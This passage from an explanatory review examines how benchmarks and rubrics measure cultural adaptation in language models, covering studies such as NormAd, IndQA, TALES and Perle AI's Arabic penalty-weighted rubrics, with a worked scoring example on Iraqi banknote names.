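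The model scores are now out of date. GPT-4 scored 87.6% when the rule was stated. The best models scored 59–63% when given a value and the country, and 51–56% when given only the country. GPT-4 also wrote the scenes, which may have helped it. Two graduate students scored 95.6% when given the rule. People scored 91.6% when given only the value and the country, but that figure comes from 36 scenes. Nine students, three each from India, China and South Korea, judged those scenes for their own country.

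GPT-4's 87.6% on *NormAd* can't be compared directly with GPT-5.2's 22.2% follow rate on CCBench-Health. Both models were given the norm, but the tasks differ too much. In *NormAd*, the model judges someone else's behaviour and picks from three labels. In CCBench-Health, it has to notice that a norm bears on a medical question and change its own advice, which a model that does well on *NormAd* may still fail to do.

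An older result is still relevant to over-adaptation. When a scene neither respects nor breaks the rule supplied with it, the right label is "neutral". People labeled 98% of these scenes correctly, while five of the best models averaged 42%. The models often labeled a scene as respecting or breaking a rule that didn't apply to it. A chatbot that learns one fact about a user's culture could make a similar mistake and use that fact in answers where it isn't relevant.

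Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, measured separately whether models infer a user's culture and whether they use it in their answers, with units of measurement as the test. Their dataset, CAPRI, contains 4,992 conversations about images, for users from ten countries. A user might mention buying a thermometer from Fnac, a French retailer, and later ask what temperature the thermometer in a photo shows. The model should answer a French user in Celsius and an American user in Fahrenheit. In another task, the researchers asked the model directly where the user comes from.

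Models named the right country about 80% of the time after a single cue and almost always after two. Their choice of units improved much more slowly. Telling them to work out the user's background before answering closed most of the gap for the larger models, though smaller ones still lagged. The same kind of instruction raised GPT-5.2's follow rate in CCBench-Health only from .065 to .103.

The difference makes sense because knowing a user's country is nearly enough to choose the right units, though Miao and colleagues had to leave the UK out of the questions on distance and room size because British people mix metric and imperial units. Knowing the country is much less help in predicting whether a patient fasts or wants her family involved. A model that correctly guesses "Nepali" from the greeting *Namaste* still has to find out what this person prefers on such matters. If it infers the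 norm from the country alone, it is relying on a stereotype, and a rubric that gives credit for the result rewards stereotyping.

### What models assume when cues are weak or absent

When a model has no cues about the user's culture, its guess about the user's country is a poor guide to the defaults in its answers. When Miao and colleagues asked models for the user's country without supplying any cue, the most common response was that it was unknown, and the most common guess was the United States. Yet the models mostly answered in metric units, which the United States doesn't generally use, and gave prices in dollars.

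How often models default to American answers also depends on the subject of the question. *Location Not Found* asked 32 models questions such as when the tax year ends, in 12 languages, with no location given. In languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses. If models had given only local answers, it would have appeared in 26%, because some countries share the American answer. The excess over this baseline was 7 percentage points for questions on leisure and culture, but roughly 23 to 30 for those on government and infrastructure or on language.

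Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, put 1,320 open questions about customs to eight models in each of 24 languages. A typical question asks what values shape family life, without naming a place. The models usually chose a country where the language of the question is official, with shares from 43% for Command-R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. With those countries excluded, Japan came first for five models and the United States for two, and the two tied for Gemini. In English alone, the eight models referred to Japan 2,893 times in 10,560 answers.

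The prompt told the models to choose the place themselves, so asking which country the user meant or describing several would have gone against it. The study therefore shows which country a model favors when it has to pick one, not that a chatbot would give Japanese advice to a user in Brazil. The researchers also compared models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. References were spread more evenly across countries before this training. In the models whose intermediate stages the researchers could examine, most of the concentration appeared when the model learned from example answers.

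A user's name is also a weak cue, because it can reflect a grandparent's country, a spouse's country or a religion without showing which norms the user follows. Varadarajan and colleagues cite *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that models given a user's name rely on assumptions about the majority culture it suggests. They also cite work showing that models guess demographic traits from a user's language and return to stereotypes even when the user has stated those traits.

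Names in a model's output can mislead evaluators. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected stories and news items that 12 models had written in English, French and Chinese, and extracted 4,562 cultural markers such as foods, festivals, places and personal names. They then trained a classifier to guess which of the three languages each marker came from, a task where chance accuracy is .333.

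| Version of the marker | Accuracy of the guess |
|---|---|
| In the original language | .991 |
| Translated into English | .721 |
| Translated, with names masked | .558 |

Only about a third of the original advantage over chance remained after the two controls. Wording reveals the language in the first row, as one would expect, but names of people and places also account for much of the advantage in the second. This study didn't test how models respond to users, and the remaining third isn't proof of cultural understanding. A story can seem French because a character is called Monsieur Léon, so if a rubric criterion only requires a story to "reflect French culture", a model could pass it by changing the names. Scoring the same story again with the names masked would show how much they had contributed to the score.

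### Adapt, stay general or ask

Researchers disagree about what a model should do with a weak cue. Miao and colleagues favour adapting, at least for units, and put the idea as a formula:

P(answer | conversation) = sum over backgrounds B of P(answer | conversation, B) × P(B | conversation)

The model should weight each possible answer by how likely the user is to have the background it suits. If the conversation makes a French background 90% likely, Celsius gets most of the weight. The study uses units of measurement because they are fairly safe to adapt. For other subjects, it lists the risks that a model may overcorrect, ignore people with two cultures, or repeat stereotypes.

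Rao and colleagues are more cautious. Their ethics statement says that models should adapt to preferences users provide, without imposing cultural norms, and that users should be able to opt out. It adds that people may see too much adaptation as mimicry and feel manipulated. This comes close to an argument for asking users their preferences, since a model can't follow preferences nobody has given, but Rao and colleagues don't propose that. A general answer at least avoids assigning the user an identity, although an answer that seems general may be American, as the results of *Location Not Found* suggest.

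Each benchmark builds in a position on this question, often without saying so.

| Benchmark | If the model adapts | If it stays general | If it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varadarajan and colleagues | Gains on norms the persona follows, loses on norms the persona avoids | The reverse | Probably loses on norms the persona follows, which call for a specific accommodation |
| Miao and colleagues | Correct if the unit fits the country | Not possible, since the answer must be one value and one unit | Wrong |
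| *Location Not Found* | No penalty, unless the answer is the American one more often than local answers would be | Counts towards American bias if a list of countries includes the United States | Lowers the bias score, since no American answer appears |
| Fernandez de Landa and colleagues | Required | Recorded as no answer if no place can be identified | Recorded as no answer |

The third row can, oddly, favor a less informative response. One model, asked in Korean for "my" international dialling code, replied that it depends on the location and gave the codes for Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan. *Location Not Found* classifies this reply as "intrusion", the largest category of American bias, at 17.5% of responses. That objection is reasonable, because a Korean speaker probably didn't need the American code and models repeatedly chose the United States as their extra example.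 But the reply was also a sensible way to handle uncertainty for a Korean speaker living in Los Angeles. If the model had only asked where the user was, its bias score would have improved, but the user would have received less information.

Which response is best depends on how strong the cue is and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a user called Kim Ji-woo asks in English for an email turning down a manager's dinner invitation. The model could follow Korean office conventions, write a short, neutral email, or ask where the manager is from. Let p be the probability that the manager expects Korean conventions. On an invented scale, let the penalty be 1 point for using the wrong style in either direction and 0.2 for the delay of asking. The expected penalty is then 1 − p for following Korean conventions, p for the neutral email and 0.2 for asking, so asking is best when p is between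 0.2 and 0.8. If the penalty for a mistake is 5 points, as it might be in medical advice, asking is best when p is between 0.04 and 0.96.

A rubric that always rewards the Korean style, or always rewards neutrality, would mark down the best response for much of that range. One that always rewards a question would reward a model for asking what the user had already made clear, as is likely in CCBench-Health after 18 conversations. To mark fairly, rubric writers need to record how strong the cue in each prompt is and set the expected behaviour to match. CAPRI, for example, presents the same conversation at six levels, from no information through one or two cues to "I am from [country]". A rubric could accept a question or a pair of units at the lowest level and require the local unit at the highest.

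Checklists drawn from lists of national norms are especially likely to reward stereotypes. If a checklist only tests whether a response honours Afghan customs, a model that tells every Afghan woman to consult her husband gets full marks. CCBench-Health guards against this by including personas who reject the norms. A model that applied every norm to everyone would have an avoid rate near 0, and one that ignored every norm would have a follow rate near 0, so the harmonic mean of the two rates would be near 0 for both models. This protection still depends on a judge that can tell responses that follow a norm from those that avoid it.

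The norms can also be out of date. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found that Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini all gave advice that treated Japan as more collectivist than Japanese answers to the World Values Survey suggest. Respondents there accept divorce readily and report little religious belief. The models' advice for Nigeria and India was too individualist. The Japanese result isn't conclusive, because the survey's questions don't cover everything people mean by collectivism. But if rubric writers share the stereotype of Japan found in the models' advice, their rubrics will pass responses that fit it and may fail responses that fit the way many Japanese people now live.

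## Who writes the criteria, and from what?

A criterion can only test for what its writer knows, looks up or hears from others. Benchmark makers draw on four main sources: experts who write criteria for each question, notes by native speakers that a model expands into many small criteria, published collections of norms, and complaints from readers of earlier responses. The table shows one invented criterion from each source for the Korean email declining a manager's dinner invitation.

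| Source | Possible criterion |
|---|---|
| An expert on Korean business writing | Keeps the same level of honorific speech from greeting to sign-off |
| A native speaker's notes on pitfalls | Gives a reason for missing the dinner, not a bare refusal |
| A published collection of norms | Shows respect to a person of higher rank |
| Objections from Korean office workers | Does not read like an email translated from English |

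A draft translated word for word from English could show respect and give a reason, and still fail the last criterion.

### Experts writing for each question

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a benchmark for which 261 experts wrote both the questions and the criteria. The experts include a dictionary editor, a chess grandmaster and a professor who studies the temples of Odisha. IndQA has 2,278 questions on ten subjects, from food and sport to law and religion, in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. Experts also wrote the questions and criteria for Perle AI's Arabic and Saudi studies, under their own drafting rules.

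For each question, an expert wrote a prompt, an English translation, an ideal answer, and criteria for what a response should include or avoid. Each criterion is worth points based on its importance. Other experts reviewed the work, and the writer revised it until the reviewers approved it. A model checks a response against each criterion, and the score is the points earned as a share of the points available.

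An expert can spot mistakes that most readers would miss, such as confusing two styles of temple. Writing an ideal answer also makes the expert decide what a response should contain, so a response can lose marks for leaving something out. But a question from a temple scholar may test something that most people in Odisha don't know, and a model that fails it might still serve them well in daily life. The experts are also spread thinly across twelve languages and ten subjects. An even split over the 120 combinations would give each one about two experts and 19 questions, so one or two people would decide what counts as a good answer to, say, an Odia question about food.

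### What filtering for difficulty does to a score

OpenAI tested each draft question on GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5. It kept a question only if most of these models failed to give an acceptable answer, so that future models would have room to improve. Scores at launch were therefore low. Adda247, an Indian exam-preparation site, lists 34.9% for GPT-5, 34.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 20.3% for GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all three.

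GPT-5 earned 34.9% of the credit on the hard questions left after the filter removed those that similar models answered well. That doesn't mean it could handle only about a third of questions on Indian culture. It would presumably have scored higher on the full set of drafts, but the launch figures aren't enough to estimate by how much.

Filtering also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B each answer 700 of 1,000 draft questions well. Both succeed on 560, each succeeds alone on another 140, and both fail on 160. If the benchmark keeps only the 300 questions that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 47%, although they did equally well on the full set. IndQA's filter is milder, because a majority of models must reject a question and the rubrics give partial credit, but it creates a bias in the same direction. OpenAI warns that the filter could put all of its models at a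 disadvantage against other companies' models. The 0.6-point gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is therefore very weak evidence of which was better.

OpenAI's second caveat is that IndQA does not rank languages, because each language has different questions. The filter can also hide differences in how well models handle each language. If the test models handled 80 of 100 draft Hindi questions well but only 40 of 100 draft Odia questions, the filter would leave 20 Hindi questions and 60 Odia ones, all of which the models had failed. The two languages would then look about equally hard.

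OpenAI recommends using IndQA to track one family of models over time, but the filter affects that comparison too. If A in the example is an old model and B is its successor, the score rises from 0% to 47% with no real improvement. Some of the apparent progress from GPT-4o to any later model that wasn't used for filtering will likewise be an effect of the filter.

Keeping only the questions that test models fail also raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong ideal answer, so good responses to them are marked as failures, and the models also fail 190 of the 950 sound questions. The filter keeps all 50 faulty questions and those 190 sound ones, which raises the faulty share from 5% to 21%. Peer review should catch some of these mistakes. It would be stricter to have a second expert answer each remaining question without seeing the first expert's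 ideal answer.

### Everyday knowledge instead of expertise

Branco and colleagues avoided questions requiring specialist knowledge in Tuguesice-PT, their set of 327 questions about Portuguese culture. A program checks the short answers by matching text, so the set has no rubric. Its writing guidelines are still useful here because they are unusually detailed, with good and bad examples for nearly every rule. Nine undergraduates aged 19 to 25 wrote the questions after a practice round. A separate team of adjudicators removed duplicates and rejected questions that broke the rules, and many of the bad examples come from those rejections.

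According to the guidelines, anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal should know the answer to each question. "Who was the first king?" is acceptable, but a question about the founder of the newspaper *Diário de Notícias* is not. The researchers also wanted to exclude tourist clichés, meaning customs that look picturesque to outsiders. Their example is a BLEnD question about how people in Greece celebrate New Year's Day. The guidelines rule out stereotypes and questions about what people "usually" say, because these generalisations have exceptions and local people disagree about them. They allow "What is the capital of stone soup?", which few outsiders would think to ask.

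The rules exclude clichés, but they also exclude much of daily life, because every question must have one short, undisputed answer. A question about how to turn down a manager's invitation would be excluded because it has many good answers. The accepted examples include the year of the republican revolution and the number of World Cups the national football team has won. Both facts can be found in an encyclopedia, although Branco and colleagues criticise other datasets for testing encyclopedic knowledge.

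The guidelines also prefer questions that ChatGPT and similar models get wrong, and they tell writers not to mention Portugal. Together, these two rules favour questions for which a model has trouble guessing the country. The researchers tested the models on each question alone, and again with an instruction to assume the context of Portuguese culture:

| Model | Question alone | With the instruction |
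|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8% | 77.7% |
| Gervásio 70B, a version of Llama tuned for Portuguese | 39.8% | 60.9% |
| Llama 70B | 25.7% | 63.3% |

Branco and colleagues consider the second column inflated, because people don't tell a chatbot which country they mean. That is a fair point about real use, but the column also shows that Gemini could answer more than three-quarters of the questions once it knew the country. Gervásio beat Llama by 14 points without the instruction and fell slightly behind with it, so its extra training seems mainly to have taught it to assume Portugal. The instruction changed Gemini's score by less than one point on a comparable set that the team built from BLEnD questions, which usually name the country. A low score on Tuguesice-PT therefore often reflects a failure to infer the context, even though the questions appear to test knowledge.

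### Notes turned into many small criteria

Innodata, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, created the Innodata Cultural Alignment Benchmark, and its own staff describe it in *Cultural Alignment of LLMs Is More Than Just Trivia. It’s Applied Understanding* (Sheffield and Steuck, 2026). They explain that native speakers wrote the 1,400 prompts without help from AI. Each of the seven languages has 150 requests for text and 50 for images. The writers built the cultural context into each situation but did not explain it.

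In one prompt, a politics teacher at a Chinese middle school has to teach Marxism's view of faith. The class includes a few Christian students and one Muslim student, and the teacher wants to cover the material fully without hurting their feelings. The Chinese curriculum requires the material, so the teacher may not be able to skip the topic or present Marxism as one view among many, as a model might suggest. A better response would separate explaining the Marxist position from endorsing it and avoid singling out any student.

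Each prompt comes with two notes. "Key cultural context" describes what a local reader would know, such as the requirements of the curriculum, and "Common pitfalls" lists mistakes an outsider might make. An AI system drafts both notes, and the native speaker who wrote the prompt revises them. A model then turns the notes into pass-or-fail criteria. For the teacher's question, one criterion could be "Does not advise leaving out the required material" (an invented example).

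Innodata adds the same eight general questions to every rubric, including whether the response is honest about the limits of its cultural knowledge. One of the eight doesn't apply to text responses. The benchmark has 1,400 prompts, each with 15 to 29 criteria, for a total of 30,604. The general questions account for 11,200 of these, or more than a third.

This method can capture knowledge that no list of norms would contain, because the notes concern one situation. Splitting the notes into small criteria also shows which part of a response went wrong. However, anything missing from the notes will probably be missing from the rubric too. Starting from an AI draft adds to this risk, since correcting a wrong sentence is easier than noticing a missing one.

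Language specialists reviewed a random 30% of the rubrics, with raw agreement above 95%. This is evidence that the criteria were accurate, but people who review a finished list may not notice what is missing and may be inclined to accept what they see. Innodata's experts agreed with 97.0% of the LLM judges' marks when they could see those marks, while agreement was 92.4% when experts marked a different sample of responses blind.

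Innodata gives two conflicting accounts of who wrote the rubrics. On the benchmark's web page, *Native Language Experts Created This Benchmark. Here's How Well Models (Mis)understood Culture* (2026), Sheffield and Steuck say that native speakers wrote "every prompt and rubric from scratch". In their longer article, they describe rubrics that a model generated from notes an AI system had drafted. The longer account is more believable because it is more detailed and less flattering to the product.

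In the benchmark's main result, "explicit" criteria cover requested content and "implicit" criteria cover expected content. Models failed 9.2% of explicit criteria on cultural knowledge and 21.3% of implicit ones. As with *ResearchRubrics*, the gap may exist only because the implicit criteria are more demanding. The image quality results support this explanation, because models failed explicit criteria more often there. Sheffield and Steuck point out that an explicit criterion might require a banner with exact Chinese text, while an implicit one might only require a composition that reflects local sensibilities.

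Innodata also ranks languages by difficulty, with Levantine Arabic hardest and English third. Since different people wrote different prompts for each language, OpenAI's warning about IndQA applies here too. The Arabic prompts may have been harder, or their rubrics stricter.

### Criteria from collections of norms

Other researchers start from norms already on record, as Varadarajan and colleagues did with their model-written checklists. In *Cultural Compass*, Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) built a test of open-ended responses from the etiquette norms that Rao and colleagues had assembled for *NormAd*. They planned 40 prompts for each norm by combining four kinds of request, five types of scenario, and versions with and without the country's name. One LLM judge picks the norms relevant to a prompt, and a second decides whether the response violates any of them.

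The researchers separate norms for how people treat each other from norms for how a chatbot should treat its user. Table manners belong only to the first group, since a chatbot doesn't eat. A Canadian norm against bringing up someone's wealth or relationships uninvited belongs to both. The judge checks whether a response would "encourage, validate, or justify the user's violation" of a norm between people, and whether the response itself breaks a norm for chatbots.

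In Egypt, the norm is to leave a little food on the plate. A response that tells a dinner guest to finish everything out of politeness violates this norm, but a response passes if it gives general advice and never mentions the plate. Criteria of this form catch bad advice but not missing advice. A checklist item that requires a response to mention the custom would do the reverse, so the general response would fail.

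The violation rates were 4–7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 11–15% for GPT-4o and 16–23% for Gemini 2 Flash. Naming the country lowered Gemini's rate on norms between people from 22% to 16% but raised Claude's from 4% to 7%. Cheng and colleagues offer these figures as a demonstration. They used one response per prompt and had not yet checked the judges against human experts, so changes of a few points may mean nothing.

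A collection of norms can cover many countries with little effort, but it contains only what people have put into words. Rules about gifts and punctuality are easier to write down than the right tone for a joke with a colleague. Written norms can also be oddly precise. According to one *NormAd* entry, guests in Sudan should arrive no more than 10 minutes early or 5 to 10 minutes late. Cheng and colleagues add that existing collections contain few norms about how a chatbot should behave, which a rubric for chatbot responses often needs most.

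*NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded norms as an answer key. The researchers trained one model to state which norms apply to a situation and passed its output to a second model, which wrote the response. In their example, the stated norm led the second model to add advice on suitable clothing to an answer about sunscreen. To test the first model, an LLM judge compared each generated norm with a reference norm on four scales, each from 0 to 4. The table applies these scales to an invented output, "Guests in Egypt should not finish their food." The reference norm is that leaving a small amount after a meal shows appreciation.

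| Scale | What the judge considers | Invented mark |
|---|---|---|
| Normative fidelity | Whether the core expectation is the same, including who should do what and when | 3 |
| Relevance | Whether the norm applies to the situation | 4 |
| Completeness | Whether conditions and exceptions survive, without overgeneralising or adding unsupported details | 1 |
| Overall alignment | A separate overall judgement of fidelity and fit | 3 |

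NormScore, the main figure, is the overall mark divided by four, or 0.75 here. The judge gives that mark separately, so a reader who sees only NormScore can't tell that the generated norm left out the words "a small amount".

These four scales rate norms, not responses. To score a response, the judge lists the response's claims about proper behaviour and counts those that match the reference. Coverage is the share of responses with at least one match, and Faithfulness is the average share of claims that match. A response that makes only one claim gets full marks on both if that claim matches. If it adds three sound pieces of advice that the reference doesn't mention, it keeps full marks for Coverage but drops to 0.25 for Faithfulness.

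Coverage and Faithfulness can differ widely. On consultation questions from CultureBank, a collection of norms based on TikTok and Reddit posts, a small model answering without help reached 81.3% Coverage but only 17.2% Faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an unmatched claim may still be true and that the reference may omit valid alternatives. Two people checked the matching for a sample of responses from another benchmark, SafeWorld, and agreed fairly well, with kappas of 0.68 for Coverage and 0.73 for individual claims. This supports the matching step, but the two people did not judge whether the reference norms were right.

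### Criteria from what readers object to

People often can't list the norms they live by, but they notice when a text gets them wrong. Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *TALES*, used this to build criteria for stories set in India. Nine people in focus groups and 15 in individual surveys read stories about festivals, weddings, childhood and daily life in their own regions. They marked whatever seemed wrong and explained why. The researchers grouped the objections into seven categories:

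| Category | Example of an objection |
|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | Stalls near the Golden Temple in Amritsar would not sell chicken |
| Unlikely scenario | A whole city would not be abuzz over one person's wedding |
| Cliché | Many people in South India prefer tea to filter coffee |
| Oversimplification | "Kolkata fish curry" replaces the names of particular dishes |
| Factual error | There is no desert at the edge of Jodhpur |
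| Linguistic inaccuracy | *Phuphaji* is an uncle, but the story uses it for an aunt |
| Logical error | A temple priest would not be called Father Thomas |

A norm collection probably wouldn't contain a rule about filter coffee, and a fact-checker would have no reason to object to it. One reader commented, "I would say the writer is not from India." But the 24 participants all came from one academic institution and averaged about 24 years old, and GPT-4 had written all the stories in English. Older people, or people reading in Tamil or Punjabi, might have objected to other things.

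The researchers then recruited 108 annotators from 71 places to mark errors in 540 stories written by six models in English and 13 Indian languages. The annotators recorded 2,925 errors, and 88% of the stories had at least one. Each annotator read five stories generated for that person, and no one else read those stories, whereas *JuICE* used a second check. A *TALES* count can therefore include objections particular to one person and omit errors that person missed.

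It also gives an advantage to stories that contain little culture. The researchers counted the culturally specific items in each story, such as foods, clothes and rituals:

| | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per story | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Culturally specific items per story | 45.7 | 87.1 |
| Share of those items with an error | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| How relatable readers found the story (1 to 5) | 3.3 | 4.1 |

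Llama made the fewest errors per story of the six models, but its stories also had the fewest cultural details. Gemini's stories had slightly more errors but nearly twice as many details, and readers found them more relatable. Similarly, cultural errors per story fell from 0.8 in English to 0.4 in the languages with the least training data, where stories also had fewer cultural details. Across all stories, the correlation between errors and relatability ratings was only −0.27, so readers evidently care about more than the absence of mistakes.

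The objections also show that many errors don't come from ignorance. Bhagat and colleagues turned the objections into 1,683 short questions, such as where in Manipur a particular statue stands. On average, the six models correctly answered 77% of the English questions and 60% of those in Indian languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 78% of the English questions that were drawn from its own mistakes, so a short-answer test would give it credit for much of the knowledge it had failed to use in its stories.

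Researchers could catch omissions by asking local people what they expect in a story before showing it to them. For a market scene in Kolkata, they might name particular fish or sweets, and a criterion could require at least one. But people often think of the most famous details first. A checklist made this way for Chennai might well require filter coffee, and so reward the cliché that readers complained about.

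## How does a rubric with penalties work, from prompt to score?

A penalty criterion has a negative weight, so it subtracts points when a response contains the error it describes. Penalty criteria let one rubric combine a checklist of required content with a count of errors.

Two 2026 studies by Perle AI show the method in detail. Abdoli and colleagues tested three models on 103 prompts about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic, and native speakers marked 302 responses. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues tested four newer models on 31 prompts about Saudi dialect and recorded 466 errors in the 124 responses. Perle sells evaluations and labelled data, according to Built In's company profile *Perle, Inc*, so it has a commercial interest in the Saudi study's conclusion that Arabic models need expert human marking.

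### Before and after the responses

The experts work in two phases. In the first, before any model under test has answered, an expert writes a prompt in the dialect. One Saudi prompt asks what a brother wants when he says something that literally means "blue the grocery and come back", which is a request for someone to dash to the shop. The expert tries the prompt on a model, discards the response, and revises or drops the prompt if the response was perfect. The expert then breaks the correct answer into positive criteria and gives each one a weight. Every model's response to that prompt is scored against the same positive criteria.

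The expert repeats the second phase for each response, first passing or failing it on every positive criterion, then reading it for errors and writing a penalty criterion for each error. Two responses to the same prompt can therefore have different penalties. The expert also tags each failure with a type, such as omission, hallucination (a made-up fact) or cultural misattribution (linking a term or custom to the wrong place, group or thing).

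Experts write the positive criteria before reading the responses, so they can't shape them to suit a response. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues say this makes the comparison between models fair. However, this safeguard doesn't cover the penalties, which depend on how closely the expert read each response and how many faults they thought were worth recording.

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) also fixed the penalties in advance in *PRBench*, a benchmark of legal and financial questions. It comes from Scale AI, another company that sells data labelling. One penalty applies if a response discusses an irrelevant section of the US tax code. They scored all 20 models against the same list, but a fixed list misses errors that nobody predicted. A benchmark could use the same list for every model and still catch most of these errors by pooling the penalties that experts wrote for all the responses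 to a prompt, then checking every response against the pool.

The trial run in the first phase also lowers the scores. It is a milder filter than OpenAI's for IndQA, since it uses one response and removes only prompts that a model answered perfectly. Still, the average expert score of 36.2% in the Arabic study covers only prompts that a model had already failed to answer perfectly.

### The six drafting rules

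Abdoli and colleagues gave their experts six rules for writing criteria:

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive | Criteria don't overlap, and together they cover a perfect answer |
| Complete | A response that meets every positive criterion and triggers no penalty really is a good answer |
| Non-overlapping | Each fact or cultural point appears in only one criterion |
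| Atomic | Each criterion tests one thing |
| Self-contained | The text holds everything needed to mark the response |
| Verifiable without a search | The marker needs only the rubric and the response, so the criterion lists any acceptable alternatives |

The third rule repeats part of the first, and the sixth mostly follows from the fifth. None of the rules is specific to culture. *PRBench* has nearly the same rules for law and finance. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a general guide that illustrates atomicity with two facts about George Washington, "First U.S. president" and "served two terms", which have to be separate criteria. The guide also suggests that a model should fail about half of a rubric's items, which is another reason not to read a rubric score as a share of what a model knows.

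Suppose an expert drafts this criterion for the prompt about what Iraqis call the 25,000 and 10,000 dinar banknotes: "Gives the correct everyday names for both notes and explains them well." A response with one correct name would half pass. The marker would need to know both names already, and "well" could mean anything. The rules turn it into three criteria:

- Gives the 25,000 dinar note the Iraqi name that comes from its red colour (with the name written out).
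- Gives the 10,000 dinar note the Iraqi name that comes from its green colour (with the name written out).
- Explains that the names come from the colours of the notes.

Someone who had never been to Iraq could mark all three criteria. The completeness rule then requires the expert to consider what else a perfect answer needs. The study's actual rubric has these three criteria and two more, on sticking to the notes in the question and using natural Iraqi dialect.

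### Scoring one answer

The study prints the full rubric for one response to the banknote prompt. The response, from Meta's model Muse Spark, failed every positive criterion and triggered six penalties.

| Criterion | Weight | Points received |
|---|---|---|
| Correct name for the 25,000 note | +10 | 0 |
| Correct name for the 10,000 note | +10 | 0 |
| Names come from the notes' colours | +8 | 0 |
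| Stays with the two notes in the question | +5 | 0 |
| Authentic Iraqi dialect and natural phrasing | +4 | 0 |
| Gives the word for 250 dinars as the name of the 25,000 note | −6 | −6 |
| Gives a term for 1,000 US dollars as a name for 10,000 dinars | −5 | −5 |
| Gives a term for 100 US dollars as a name for 100,000 dinars | −5 | −5 |
| Invents a name for 50,000 dinars | −4 | −4 |
| Explains the names by inflation after 2003 | −4 | −4 |
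| Ends by asking for more information | −2 | −2 |

The maximum counts only the positive weights, and the score is the net number of points as a percentage of that maximum:

maximum = 10 + 10 + 8 + 5 + 4 = 37

score = 100 × (points earned − points deducted) / maximum = 100 × (0 − 26) / 37 = −70.3%

Other responses to the same prompt, all hypothetical, show how the formula weighs different strengths and faults:

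| Response | Earned | Deducted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three facts right, with the same six errors | 28 | 26 | 5.4% |
| All three facts right, with no penalties | 28 | 0 | 75.7% |
| Everything right except the dialect, with no penalties | 33 | 0 | 89.2% |
| "I don't know", in natural Iraqi dialect | 9 | 0 | 24.3% |

The response in the first row would have to offer the wrong names as alternatives to the right ones. It would contain everything the user asked for but score 70 points less than the same facts without the errors. It would also score less than an honest "I don't know", which could pass the criteria on focus and dialect. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues defend negative scores by arguing that a wrong answer padded with fabrications misleads people, while an empty one only fails to help. That argument is reasonable for the Muse Spark response but harder to accept for one that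 gives both correct names, although a user who can't tell which names are right might not be much better off.

Dialect carries little weight in this rubric. A response in formal Arabic could still score 89%, unless the expert added a penalty for the wrong register. An expert who thought natural speech mattered as much as the names could make dialect worth 10 points, and the same response would then score 77%.

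The rubric also does not strictly follow Abdoli and colleagues' rule that two criteria must not penalise the same error. The Muse Spark response lost the 5 points for focus because it discussed banknotes that the prompt didn't mention, and it lost another 9 for the names it gave the 50,000 and 100,000 dinar amounts. It also lost the 8 points for the correct origin because of its explanation about inflation, and then 4 more for the same explanation. The second double deduction is easier to justify, because a false explanation is worse than none.

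Because penalties add up, a response can also offset a serious error by doing well on other criteria. A response that met all five positive criteria and triggered all six penalties would still score 29.7%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes a stricter device, the failure clause. If a response meets the clause's condition, such as delaying urgent care, a whole group of criteria counts as unmet regardless of what else the response contains. In the banknote rubric, such a clause could cancel the credit for both names if the response also gives a wrong one.

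Benchmarks differ in how they handle negative totals. Akyürek and colleagues average a model's scores over all prompts and raise the average to 0 if it is negative. Muse Spark and Grok 4.3 averaged −22.9% and −8.6% on the Iraqi prompts, so both would have scored 0 under that rule.

### Why longer answers risk more

A response can earn at most 37 points on the banknote prompt, but the points it can lose are unlimited. Once it has named the notes and explained the colours, further sentences can earn very little, and each may incur a penalty. Abdoli and colleagues conclude that a long correct answer can therefore score lower than a short correct one.

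Longer texts tend to contain more errors, even relative to their length. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), about 94.5% of the facts in 100-word biographies were correct, compared with 90.5% in biographies of about 500 words. If both made ten factual claims per 100 words, the short biography would contain about 0.55 false claims and the long one about 4.75. At 4 points per error, a typical penalty in the banknote rubric, the expected deduction would rise from about 2 points to 19.

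Rubrics without penalties encourage models to include more. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that unrequested material doesn't lower the score if no criterion forbids it. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), all six LLM judges gave higher marks to longer answers to the same question, with median rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. The longer answers covered more of the criteria. Length alone didn't raise scores, since one family of models wrote answers more than twice as long as the other's and averaged about the same score. A model that can't tell what will earn marks should mention everything it can think of under such a rubric, but stop early under Perle's.

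Abdoli and colleagues don't report how long the responses were, so the evidence that length hurt models in the Arabic study is weaker than the argument. They describe Muse Spark as the best of the three models at finding the correct dialect term, and say that it then lost points by adding alternative terms, invented word origins and background. The Iraqi error counts only partly support this account. Muse Spark had 47 omissions on the Iraqi prompts, fewer than Grok's 76 but more than twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's 22. It still scored below Grok on those prompts, which is consistent with penalties for extra material outweighing the credit for correct terms.

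A direct test would be to cut each response off after its main answer and score it again. If the scores rose, the extra material had been lowering them. But the test wouldn't show whether Iraqi readers dislike such elaboration. Some may welcome a little background, and the 2-point deduction for asking for more information reflects one expert's taste.

### How much the Saudi ranking can show

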